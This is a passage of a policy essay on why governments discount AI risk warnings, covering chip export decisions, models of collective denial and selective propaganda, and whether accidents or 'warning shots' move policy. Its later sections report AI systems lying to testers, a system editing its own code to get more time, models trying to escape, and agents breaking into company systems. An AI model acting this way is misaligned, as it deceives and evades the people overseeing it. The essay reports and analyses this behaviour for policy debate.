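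Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The New York Times found that other approved buyers had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of the Chinese military. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China, so the practical damage may have been small.

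The Times also reported that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and one of Nvidia's large customers, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Passing a case to prosecutors can also be a sign that officials take it seriously. In November 2026 the department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

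Huang's access to Trump was only part of the reason the security warnings failed. Some of Trump's advisers sincerely shared Huang's view of the Chinese market, and Trump wanted a trade deal with Beijing. But Huang could repeatedly put his case to the president in person, which an analyst at the Commerce Department could not do. Meyer's finding that successful warners tend to know the decision-makers and share their outlook applies to lobbyists too. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, found something similar in the more innocent setting of aid policy. Policymakers would accept a programme whose estimated effect on enrolment was 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it, a difference larger than the entire effect of most such programmes.

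The decision also gives reason to doubt the argument that a reporting requirement would slow the United States too much in its race with China. Selling China hundreds of thousands of powerful chips would help it compete in that race.

### The case for waiting

A government's decision not to act on a warning may be reasonable. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and scientists warned that the 1918 epidemic might be about to repeat itself. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. By December about 45 million Americans had received the vaccine, no epidemic had come, and doctors had found that roughly one recipient in 100,000 developed a form of paralysis. The government stopped the programme, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control, who had recommended it, lost his job.

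Rules written too early can also cover the wrong things. The European Commission's 2021 draft did not cover general-purpose models, which many people wanted to regulate two years later. Legislators could still add them because they hadn't passed the law yet. If they had passed it sooner, Europe would have had a new law that left out the most important systems. Early rules may also entrench the companies that helped to write them.

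These are arguments for waiting until more is known, and a small example shows when they work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. A rule would prevent a loss of 100 if the danger is real, and would cost 10 either way. Acting now gains 10 on average (20% of 100, minus the cost of 10). Now suppose the government could wait a year, find out for certain whether the danger is real, and pay for the rule only if it is. If there is no chance that the rule would come too late, waiting gains 18 on average (20% of 90). Waiting remains better unless that chance is above 44%.

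But a government can also act now and repeal the rule if the danger turns out not to be real. If a tenth of the cost falls in the first year, acting now has an expected gain of 18, less an 80% chance of losing 1 on an unnecessary rule, which leaves 17.2. Waiting is better only if the chance of being too late is below about 4%.

| | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Act now and keep the rule | 10 |
| Act now and repeal the rule if the danger is unreal | 17.2 |
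| Wait a year, with no risk of being too late | 18 |
| Wait a year, with a 10% risk of being too late | 16.2 |

The numbers are invented, but they show what the two sides need to argue about. Someone who wants to wait should be able to say what the government will learn in the meantime. If it learns nothing, it has taken a risk for no benefit. Someone who wants to act now should prefer rules that the government can easily undo. A ban on whole classes of research is hard to reverse because researchers might scatter and investment might move abroad. A duty to report accidents could in principle be repealed easily, although legislators rarely find time to repeal laws.

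Waiting also makes action harder. The British scholar David Collingridge wrote in 1980 that when a technology is young, people can still control it but don't know what harm it will do, and that by the time they know, it has become too entrenched to change easily. A legislator who put off regulating AI in 2023 faced a much richer industry two years later, which was spending some of its money on elections.

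Uncertainty is a better reason for avoiding drastic measures than for doing nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of drastic measures, still want governments to collect more evidence. The state laws that the White House wanted to override help governments collect some of this evidence. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents to the state and protects employees who report dangers, so a government that really was waiting for evidence would have wanted to keep the law.

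## Why do reassuring voices carry weight?

A politician or executive who dislikes a warning about AI rarely has to answer it himself, because he can usually find a qualified person who says the danger is small or under control. Even if only one expert in ten thought so, he would have an 88% chance of finding at least one by asking twenty experts at random (1 − 0.9²⁰). Sceptics about AI catastrophe are much more common than that, and some are as eminent as anyone giving the warnings.

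The reassuring adviser also has an easier job than one who wants a government to act, because he doesn't have to convince it of his view, only leave it unsure whether the danger justifies acting. If two advisers of equal standing contradict each other, most officials will do nothing for now. The reassuring adviser has a further advantage if officials respond more to good news than to equally strong bad news, as the participants did in Vivalt and Coville's experiments.

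The reassuring adviser may still be right, but the official will find it hard to tell, because sound reassurance feels much the same as reassurance that is merely welcome.

### What people say to reassure

Some people say that the danger is far off, and a minister who believes them can leave the problem to a successor. Yann LeCun, for example, told an interviewer in March 2025 that reaching human-level AI just by making large language models bigger was "not going to happen".

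Others say that researchers are solving the problem as they go. Jan Leike, who criticised OpenAI when he left it in 2024, now works on alignment at Anthropic. In January 2026 he wrote that alignment was not solved but "increasingly looks solvable". His words carry weight because he has shown that he will criticise an employer. But a busy executive may easily misremember them as saying that alignment has been solved.

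A third group says that fear and regulation are more dangerous than AI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in January 2026 that well-respected people who tell end-of-the-world stories had "done a lot of damage", partly by scaring away investment that would make AI safer. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said in August 2025 that the "doomer narratives" were wrong.

Together, these three arguments are less reassuring than they may seem to an official who hears them all. If LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, Leike's success in aligning them is weak evidence about the systems that will eventually matter. If Leike is right, the dangerous systems may be close, and much depends on whether developers leave enough time to finish the alignment work. Huang mostly objects to the effects of the warnings, which could be bad even if the warnings are true.

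### Why denial spreads

People can also reassure themselves. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, built a mathematical model of how a whole organisation can ignore bad news that everyone in it has seen. It works like this:

1. The members of a group share a project. All of them see the same news about whether it is good or bad.
2. Each member either accepts the news or talks himself out of it.
3. Each decides whether to keep working on the project.
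4. While they wait for the outcome, they enjoy or dread the future they expect.
5. The project succeeds or fails.

At the end, each person receives

*U* = θ × [α*e* + (1 − α)*E*]

Here θ is the value of the project. It is positive if the news was good. In a dangerous venture, it is negative if the news was bad, and carrying on then does harm. *e* is 1 if the person keeps working and 0 if he stops, and *E* is the average of everyone else's choices. α is the share of his outcome that depends on his own choice, and 1 − α is the share that depends on the others.

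He also cares about his feelings along the way. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, his total wellbeing is

(the *U* he gets) + *s* × (the *U* he expects) − *c* × *e* − *m*

where *s* is how much hope and dread matter to him, *c* is the cost of working, and *m* is the trouble of talking himself out of bad news.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that θ is +10 for a good project and −10 for a bad one, and that the project has a 90% chance of being good before any news arrives. Let α = 0.2, *s* = 0.25, *c* = 1 and *m* = 0. When bad news arrives, anyone who accepts it stops working, while anyone who denies it keeps working and goes back to being 90% sure that the project is good.

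| | He accepts the news | He denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else accepts it | 0 | −0.8 |
| Everyone else denies it | −10 | −9 |

Denial loses him 3 points in either row, 1 from the work and 2 from his own share of the damage. If the others accept the news, they stop, and he has nothing to dread. Denial then gives him only a hope worth 2.2, which doesn't make up for the 3 he loses. If the others deny the news, they carry on and do him 8 points of harm whatever he does. Accepting the news then brings a dread that takes away 2 more points. Denial replaces that dread with a hope worth 2, a gain of 4, which is more than the 3 he loses, so he joins them. Everyone ends up at −9, though they would all be at 0 if everyone accepted the news.

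The result depends on θ being negative when the news is bad. If other people's overconfidence helps a person, as it can on a sports team, their denial makes the bad news less bad for him and easier to face. Bénabou's general rule, which he calls "Mutually Assured Delusion", is that denial spreads when it harms others and limits itself when it benefits them.

A reassuring authority lowers *m*, the effort of persuading oneself that all is well. Bénabou includes in this the effort of searching for welcome evidence and avoiding certain people. If *m* were more than 1, the man in the example would face the bad news even though everyone around him denied it. A famous scientist who calls the project safe saves him that effort. Leaders have a particularly strong influence, because employees suffer more from a manager's delusions than the manager does from theirs. Bénabou shows that both realism and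 denial therefore tend to spread down a hierarchy.

A more frightening warning may not help. It gives people more reason to face the danger, because ignoring it would do more harm, but it also makes the future more dreadful to think about if everyone else carries on ignoring it. Bénabou found that when each person's fate depends mostly on what the others do, worse news can push a previously realistic group into denial.

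His evidence from real organisations comes mainly from case studies of disasters. Before the 2008 financial crisis, managers who turned mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house at the peak of the market. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns still held 30% of its shares on its last day. Many of them seem to have believed what they had been telling their customers.

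Bénabou thinks collective denial is most likely in ventures that combine a new, complex technology and large likely profits with a small chance of disaster. Advanced AI resembles these ventures, and nobody could opt out of an extinction. But he assumes that everyone has seen the same clear evidence, and AI researchers disagree about what the evidence shows. Many of the people with most to lose are also not in denial. Evan Hubinger and Neel Nanda, for example, have given public warnings. Jacob Coxon says some OpenAI staff haven't taken in the stakes, and Bénabou's model may fit them, but it doesn't fit Coxon's frightened colleagues at Anthropic.

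Bénabou also explains why people committed to a project may refuse to listen to a dissenter. Once they can no longer change course, the dissenter only spoils their hopes. Bénabou concludes that organisations should protect dissent before there is any bad news, because afterwards nobody will want to. California's protection for employees who report catastrophic risks is one such safeguard.

### How genuine studies can mislead

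Someone can reassure an official without lying. In December 1953, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to use science of their own to counter the evidence that smoking causes cancer. The following year, the research committee they set up sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet emphasising studies favourable to the industry.

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, asked whether this tactic could work on people who reason well and see only genuine results. In their model:

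1. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is new and might be a little better or a little worse. In fact it is better.
2. Scientists who think B is better test it a fixed number of times in each round. They share their results and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.
3. Policymakers run no tests. They start out favouring A, listen to some of the scientists and revise their beliefs by the same rule.
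4. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those in which B did badly.

In many runs, the scientists became more than 99% sure that B was better while the policymakers became nearly certain that it was worse, even though nobody had faked or hidden a study.

The trick works because small studies often come out wrong by chance. Suppose B succeeds 60% of the time. It will succeed in fewer than half the trials in about 17% of ten-trial studies, compared with about 2% of hundred-trial studies.

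Now let thirty scientists each run ten trials. B succeeds in about 180 of the 300, and anyone who saw all of them would be practically certain that it was better. But about five of the thirty studies show it succeeding less than half the time, with 18 successes in 50 trials between them. An official thinks there is a 25% chance that B succeeds 60% of the time and a 75% chance that it succeeds only 40% of the time. He listens to five scientists with typical results, which gives him 30 successes in 50 trials. The propagandist then sends him the five bad studies. He has now seen 48 successes and 52 failures, so his odds on B become

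(0.25 ÷ 0.75) × (0.6 ÷ 0.4)⁴⁸⁻⁵² ≈ 0.066

This is a probability of about 6%. He has followed Bayes' rule perfectly and moved away from the truth.

He could have protected himself by listening to more scientists. With ten typical scientists instead of five, he would have seen 78 successes in 150 trials, and his belief in B would have risen to 79%. Larger studies would also have helped, because if each scientist had run a hundred trials, the propagandist would more often than not have had nothing to send.

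More research does not necessarily help, however. If the number of scientists grows but the official still listens to only five, the propagandist has more bad studies to choose from. Weatherall and colleagues also found that passing on other people's results could mislead policymakers more effectively than paying for new ones. Propagandists can also fund honest scientists whose research happens to suit them. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research showed that asbestos causes lung cancer, because his work gave it something else to blame.

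This suggests how sincere reassurance can serve a commercial interest. Without bribing anyone, a company can find a sceptic who already agrees with it, then invite him to conferences and quote him to legislators so that people hear his views more often.

The model's main assumption is that the official treats the forwarded studies as an ordinary sample. If he knew that the sender withheld everything unfavourable, he would give them much less weight. The bigger difficulty in applying the model to AI is that nobody can run repeated trials of whether superhuman AI kills people. AI also differs from tobacco, where companies concealed a growing consensus, because AI researchers have not reached one. The model fits narrower questions better, such as how often AI models deceive their users, where testers run many small experiments with varying results. An official who reads only the reassuring experiments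 could easily be misled, like the one in the example. So could an official who reads only the alarming ones, which campaigners have an incentive to send him.

Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one study from each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two studies at random. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to give balanced coverage of controversial subjects, and the tobacco industry exploited this rule. Balance probably distorts the AI debate less, because experts really are divided. But a debate between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who hold the two extreme views, leaves out the many researchers in between.

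### Are the warnings themselves marketing?

Critics of the AI companies contrast them with the tobacco industry. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that cigarette makers responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives respond by talking about a greater harm in the future. He argues that this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and lets the executives present themselves as the only people who can control their technology. He points out that a 2021 European Commission document did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, then praised American companies' voluntary rules.

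Calling a product dangerous can also make it sound powerful. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that an executive who says his technology could destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power", and so its market value. It notes that the same companies ask for huge investments and looser environmental rules to build the technology faster. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists other benefits to companies, such as easier recruitment, and adds that academics who talk about extinction may promote these corporate interests unintentionally.

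The accusation also comes from people who want less regulation. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened legislators into writing rules that suited it. Kayser-Bril, by contrast, suspects the companies of using the warnings to escape regulation.

If the companies hoped that talk of extinction would protect them from regulation, the talk did not work well at first. Europe's AI Act gained duties for developers of general models later in the same year as the extinction statement, and OpenAI and Google later opposed SB 1047, a bill based on much the same warning. Kayser-Bril's strongest example is Elon Musk, who started an AI company soon after calling for a pause. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed that call, so Musk's conduct is weak evidence about them.

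The warnings may not even be good advertising. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) compares AI companies with airlines, which learned to keep safety out of their advertisements. By the 1930s, airlines avoided pictures of mountains, night flights and even maintenance work, in case these made people think of crashes. Anthropic, by contrast, ran a television advertisement that opened with a burning house and then showed rows of tombstones. Sam Altman said he had thought it was satire. Dario Amodei denies that talk of risk has turned the public against AI, and blames the industry for not yet delivering enough of the benefits it promised.

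But Gioino also thinks the warnings have impressed engineers, investors and corporate customers, who take them as a sign of diligence. Anthropic sells much of its product to companies, so a reputation for worrying could be worth a great deal to it even if it alarms everyone else. Listeners should therefore trust an executive's warnings somewhat less, and the executive's reassurances too, since the company can profit from both. They can't judge from the motive whether the danger is real, but they can ask people who don't profit from either answer. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the industry freely.

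### Do warnings distract from present harms?

A related complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. In June 2023 an editorial in Nature told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This complaint can also reassure officials, because it gives them a respectable reason to put the warnings aside. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that current problems deserved our full attention. That view suited Meta, which opposed rules on its most advanced models, but researchers such as Timnit Gebru, who are among the industry's harshest critics, also hold it.

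*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

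The result is more convincing because Hoes was no obvious ally of those who warn about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her referring to "sci-fi doom" when she announced the finding. The essay concludes more broadly that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others too.

Setting a government's priorities, however, is different from reading headlines in a survey. It is easier for a person to worry about two things at once than for a minister to find time for two bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether long-term risks draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present ones. Hoes likewise told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"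 come at the expense of present ones.

Swoboda and colleagues examined the argument at the level of institutions. They set it out roughly as follows.

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies steer it towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from real harms today.
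3. So it distracts from real harms today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises of the argument and conclude that it is largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion between 2022 and 2023, but they think ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the alarm. Executives have influence in most industries, and in tobacco and energy they used it to play risks down. Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the same season that he vetoed SB 1047, and President Biden's executive order dealt with bias and fraud as well as catastrophe.

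Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so critics can fairly say that he has an interest in the answer. A few laws do deal with present harms, but there might have been more without the talk of extinction. The paper concedes that some trade-offs are real. A team that spends its year removing bias from training data has less time to study whether a model might evade control, and vice versa.

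*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why we shouldn't care about both extinction and present harms, and the connections between them. Some measures address both. If a company must report serious incidents and let outsiders examine its models, regulators can learn about discrimination as well as loss of control. The two causes compete more directly for research grants and parliamentary time. To show that extinction has crowded out present harms, critics would need figures on how the money and time were divided before and after 2023, and an estimate of how they would have been divided otherwise. Bristow and colleagues recommend settling such disputes with evidence where possible.

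### How to tell sound reassurance from welcome reassurance

Officials who cannot judge the technical arguments can still ask an adviser what he predicts, what he would lose by being wrong, and what would change his mind. They should ask the same questions of people who warn them.

LeCun has made predictions that others could check. In January 2022 he said that a model trained only on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the end of that year chatbots could answer questions about situations like this. He deserves credit for being specific, but the mistake is a reason to be cautious about his later claims about what language models cannot do. People who warn about AI get things wrong too. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was too early for the software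 industry as a whole, although Coxon said in October 2026 that AI was writing most of the code at AI companies. Huang's claim that warnings have done a lot of damage is much harder to check, as is a warning that AI could end humanity at some unspecified time.

People with a lot to lose do not always see the risk clearly. The employees of Bear Stearns had a great deal to lose and still did not. Bénabou suggests that people with a stake in the outcome are especially likely to deceive themselves. He cites an experiment by Guy Mayraz in which people predicted a future price after learning whether they would be buyers or sellers. Their predictions varied with what they stood to gain, even though Mayraz paid them for accuracy.

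An official should look for an adviser who loses something by being inaccurate but has little stake in which answer is true. Superforecasters come closest, because their reputation depends on their record. Their low estimates of the risk are better reassurance than anything a chip manufacturer can offer, though nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to use it. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds AI by a different method, so he will lose money and reputation if language models prove to be enough. But he also had to persuade investors that they wouldn't be. Among those who warn about AI, Coxon gave up shares to speak, which is good evidence that he was sincere but not that he was right. A safety researcher whose institute depends on public alarm has a stake in the answer, much as Huang does.

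Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, changed his mind about whether AI could cause human extinction. In 2016 he dismissed the idea, asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was saying that AI posed an existential risk, although Swoboda and colleagues note that he was more worried about malicious people than about a superintelligence. It would have been more useful if he had said in 2016 what would alarm him. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project did this when they agreed that certain findings of dangerous abilities by 2030 would raise their estimates of the risk. Someone who says that alignment looks solvable could also name a test result that would make it look less so.

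Some people who warn of extinction find this question harder to answer. If they think a dangerous AI would behave well to deceive its testers, good behaviour in tests won't reassure them. They may be right, but then an official can't use ordinary tests to decide between them and the sceptics. Those giving the warnings would have to name other evidence, such as a reliable way to read an AI's aims from its internal workings, and say how much their estimate of the risk would fall if researchers found one.

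## Would an accident, or a system caught misbehaving, change minds?

Many people who doubt that argument will move governments expect an accident to do it. They hope for a warning shot, an incident that reveals a danger without causing the full catastrophe. Others who fear AI have long predicted that no clear warning shot will come, or that people will explain it away. Most of these predictions predate mid-2026, when AI agents broke into real companies' systems, so we can compare them with what happened next.

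### Smoke without an alarm

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. When three real students sat together, nobody reported it in five of the eight groups, even when the smoke made them cough.

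If three students each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). In the experiment, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%). Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause extinction, applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish, so each tried to appear calm while checking how the others reacted. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are drills or faults, but people can leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

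Yudkowsky predicted that there would be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, because people could dispute every sign that it was near. For example, when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without being generally intelligent, and a sceptic can say something similar about each new achievement. Yudkowsky was writing mainly about signs that AGI was near, but the same reasoning applies to signs that it is dangerous.

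The May 2023 extinction statement was meant to be an alarm of this kind, yet most governments did little. Fear of embarrassment therefore cannot be the only thing that stops people from acting.

Yudkowsky also proposed a "law of continued failure", under which an institution incompetent enough to make a gross mistake will not suddenly become competent when the mistake causes a disaster. But some institutions do improve after disasters. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created a federal agency to control air traffic. Yudkowsky could reply that American aviation was already fairly competent, but if we can only judge an institution's competence by how it responded, we can't use the law to predict its response.

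### Alarms that come too early

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Many people ridiculed him, and Google fired him. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares named an effect after him in *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*. They say the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm about AI too early. Everyone else correctly dismisses it because the technology is still weak, and then keeps dismissing such alarms out of habit as the technology improves.

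Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples of early signs. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic lied to the researchers testing them. A system called the AI Scientist tried to change its own code to get more time for a task. They accept that none of these systems was dangerous, and that nobody knows whether the systems were really deceptive or just acting out the role of a rogue AI. But they say people used to describe this sort of behaviour as a warning sign, and that the world "has done nothing in response".

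That is too strong, because researchers now study deception in AI models and companies publish the results of tests for it. The ridicule of Lemoine's own claim also did not keep serious people away from the subject for long. Anthropic hired a researcher to work on the welfare of AI systems in 2024 and announced a research programme on it in 2025. But a small research programme costs a company very little, and Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for much more.

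People who promise to act after a warning shot seldom say what would count as one. A warning shot is by definition less than the worst outcome, so anyone who wants to continue can call it a minor bug that the company has since fixed. If the term just means an event that persuades people, then saying a warning shot would persuade them is trivially true. To make a prediction that could turn out false, people who make this promise would have to describe the event in advance and say what they would do in response.

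Even people who reason well can disagree more after an incident. Suppose an AI copies itself to an outside computer, and this is five times as likely to happen if AI poses a catastrophic danger as if it doesn't. Each person then multiplies their odds of danger by five, which can widen the gap between their probabilities.

| | Before | After one incident | After three independent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
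| Sceptic | 1% | 5% | 56% |
| Worried person | 30% | 68% | 98% |

The first incident makes both people more worried, but the gap between them grows from 29 percentage points to 63. Three independent incidents bring the sceptic most of the way to the other person's level of worry. If he thinks the AI was imitating science fiction all three times, he learns almost nothing new from the second and third. In that case, the Lemoine effect is partly reasonable, and a test that could distinguish imitation from a real attempt to escape would change his mind more than a fourth incident would.

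### If the developer finds out first

The first people to see an AI misbehave will often work for the company that made it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that a developer that caught its model trying to escape might keep deploying it.

A company that caught its model trying to escape might keep using it, partly for financial reasons. A model capable enough for an escape attempt to matter would probably also be very useful, and the company might depend on it for income and for its own research. Withdrawing it would help competitors who were only a few months behind. The evidence would also be ambiguous. The company might have one strange episode among millions of ordinary ones, and employees who wanted to keep using the model could say that it was playing a role or had misunderstood its instructions. Engineers could then train it not to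 repeat the behaviour, which would remove the visible sign but might not remove the cause.

Some researchers expect governments to respond strongly to an obviously misaligned system. But evidence that seems obvious to people who have seen the full records might not seem obvious to an official who has read only a summary.

Developers also have selfish reasons to be careful. The model is their most valuable property, so they don't want it to escape, and their customers don't want to buy software that might attack them. A company might therefore pause long enough to fix the particular fault and reassure its customers, but not long enough to find out whether the next model will behave the same way.

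### Reasons to expect a response

The Soviet satellite Sputnik is a good example for people who think a shocking event would change minds. After the Second World War, the American science administrator Vannevar Bush proposed a National Science Foundation with an initial budget of $33.5 million, but it got only $3.5 million in its first full year. Americans knew vaguely that the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, but few worried much about its science until it launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Within a year, Congress passed a law putting large sums into education, and by 1959 the foundation's budget had tripled.

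The launch of Sputnik gave Americans little information they could not have read in a newspaper, but it made them care and speed up their own space program. A government that sees an AI break into a well-defended network might conclude that AI is too dangerous to build, or that the country must have the best AI before China does.

Other optimists think leaders will act without an accident. They say politicians could wait until most past disasters had happened before acting, because their own lives were not at risk. An AI catastrophe could kill the politicians too, and there might be no smaller accident first. They argue that once leaders understand this, they will treat AI as seriously as the threat of war. These optimists made this version of the argument after the break-ins of July 2026, so they had some hindsight.

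Its supporters compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had exploded one. But that history is not very reassuring, because after 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, could not agree on terms, and by the mid-1980s had more than 60,000 warheads between them. Their leaders took the danger seriously and concluded that they needed more weapons. The heads of the AI companies also say they fear for humanity and continue to build, although a government, unlike them, can make every company in its country stop at once.

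Engineers may learn from an accident even if politicians don't act on it. In aviation, investigators study each crash in detail, and manufacturers and airlines change their designs and procedures without waiting for the public to panic. Learning this way requires someone to share the records of what went wrong.

### Which disasters change policy

Political scientists call a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, a 1997 book, compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as one that

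- is sudden and fairly rare,
- does harm or reveals the possibility of worse,
- affects a particular place or group, and
- becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time.

He calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much influence they will have. Many disasters get a lot of attention but change nothing.

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, reviews what makes some events more influential than others. Severe harm adds to an event's influence. Surprise does too, partly because it lets officials admit that something went wrong without taking all the blame. How people explain the event also matters, because the cause they settle on limits the remedies they will consider. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 had an obvious culprit and ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the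 following year. School shootings have many more human victims but seldom lead to new laws, because rival groups compete to explain them.

An organised group with a proposal can matter as much as the damage. In lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland says he knows of only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much as the earthquakes he discusses. Hurricanes are hardly less destructive, but seismologists and engineers work on earthquakes all the time and can tell legislators which building rules to change when one strikes. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, also found that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event. After an AI accident, AI companies would have the money and the motive to contain the issue.

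The cause of an AI accident might not be obvious at first. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the campaigner Holly Elmore imagines an AI that controls machines in intensive care units and decides to let several thousand patients die. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on another explanation. She concludes that campaigners must explain the danger before an accident, so that people will recognise it. She also thinks several incidents have already failed as warning shots because even experts could not agree on what was happening.

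One event is rarely enough to change policy. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that policy changes when experience of a problem accumulates, including in neighbouring places. This gives some reason to doubt the Lemoine effect's prediction that people will get used to AI incidents.

### A strong response: Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, so the mistake did no harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. The company had still not sent its customers new instructions by 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made much the same mistake, and about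 half of the reactor's core melted.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was the worst in the history of American commercial nuclear power, but its small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health. The response was still strong. President Carter appointed a commission within two weeks. Regulators stopped issuing new operating licences for most of a year and demanded better training and emergency plans. In December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and scores each from one to four. The cost of building a plant doubled in most cases.

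American utilities cancelled 48% of the 253 reactors they ordered between 1953 and 2008. The accident was only part of the reason. By 1976, slower growth in demand for electricity and large cost overruns had already made many projects unviable, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. The cancellations were not clearly good for public health either, because coal supplied some of the electricity instead, and air pollution from coal kills people every year.

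The regulators could respond so quickly because plants already needed their permission to open, and new ones had to wait while the regulators were in doubt. In most countries AI companies need no licence to train a model, so they can carry on while officials are in doubt. The nuclear industry also had good reason to police itself, since another accident at any plant would have hurt every company that owned one. AI companies probably have the same reason to police themselves.

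### A weak response: Covid-19

Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, but it fits Birkland's definition poorly. DeLeo and colleagues point out that it spread over months, it affected the whole world, and officials knew about it before most of the public did. It still took up far more of Congress's attention than SARS, bird flu or Ebola had.

Congress passed eleven laws on Covid-19 between March and August 2020. The first provided $8.3 billion and took two days from introduction to signature. Another provided $2 trillion three weeks later. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws paid for treatment, tests and economic relief, and that none tried to prevent a similar crisis. Prevention may be too much to ask of legislators in the middle of an emergency, and the study ends in the autumn of 2020.

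But Congress did little more once the emergency was over. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for pandemics. Congress never funded the plan, which would have cost around 3% as much as the largest relief law. In December 2022 it did pass a law that created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. In August 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $500 million of projects to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that had worked well against Covid-19.

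In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) argued that if governments could not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous after a pandemic had killed millions, they were unlikely to do better with AI, which has much more money behind it. President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in May 2025, but this was more than five years after the pandemic began, and after an election had brought in officials who blamed a laboratory for it. A government may therefore respond to a disaster only when people who already agree with a particular explanation of it come to power.

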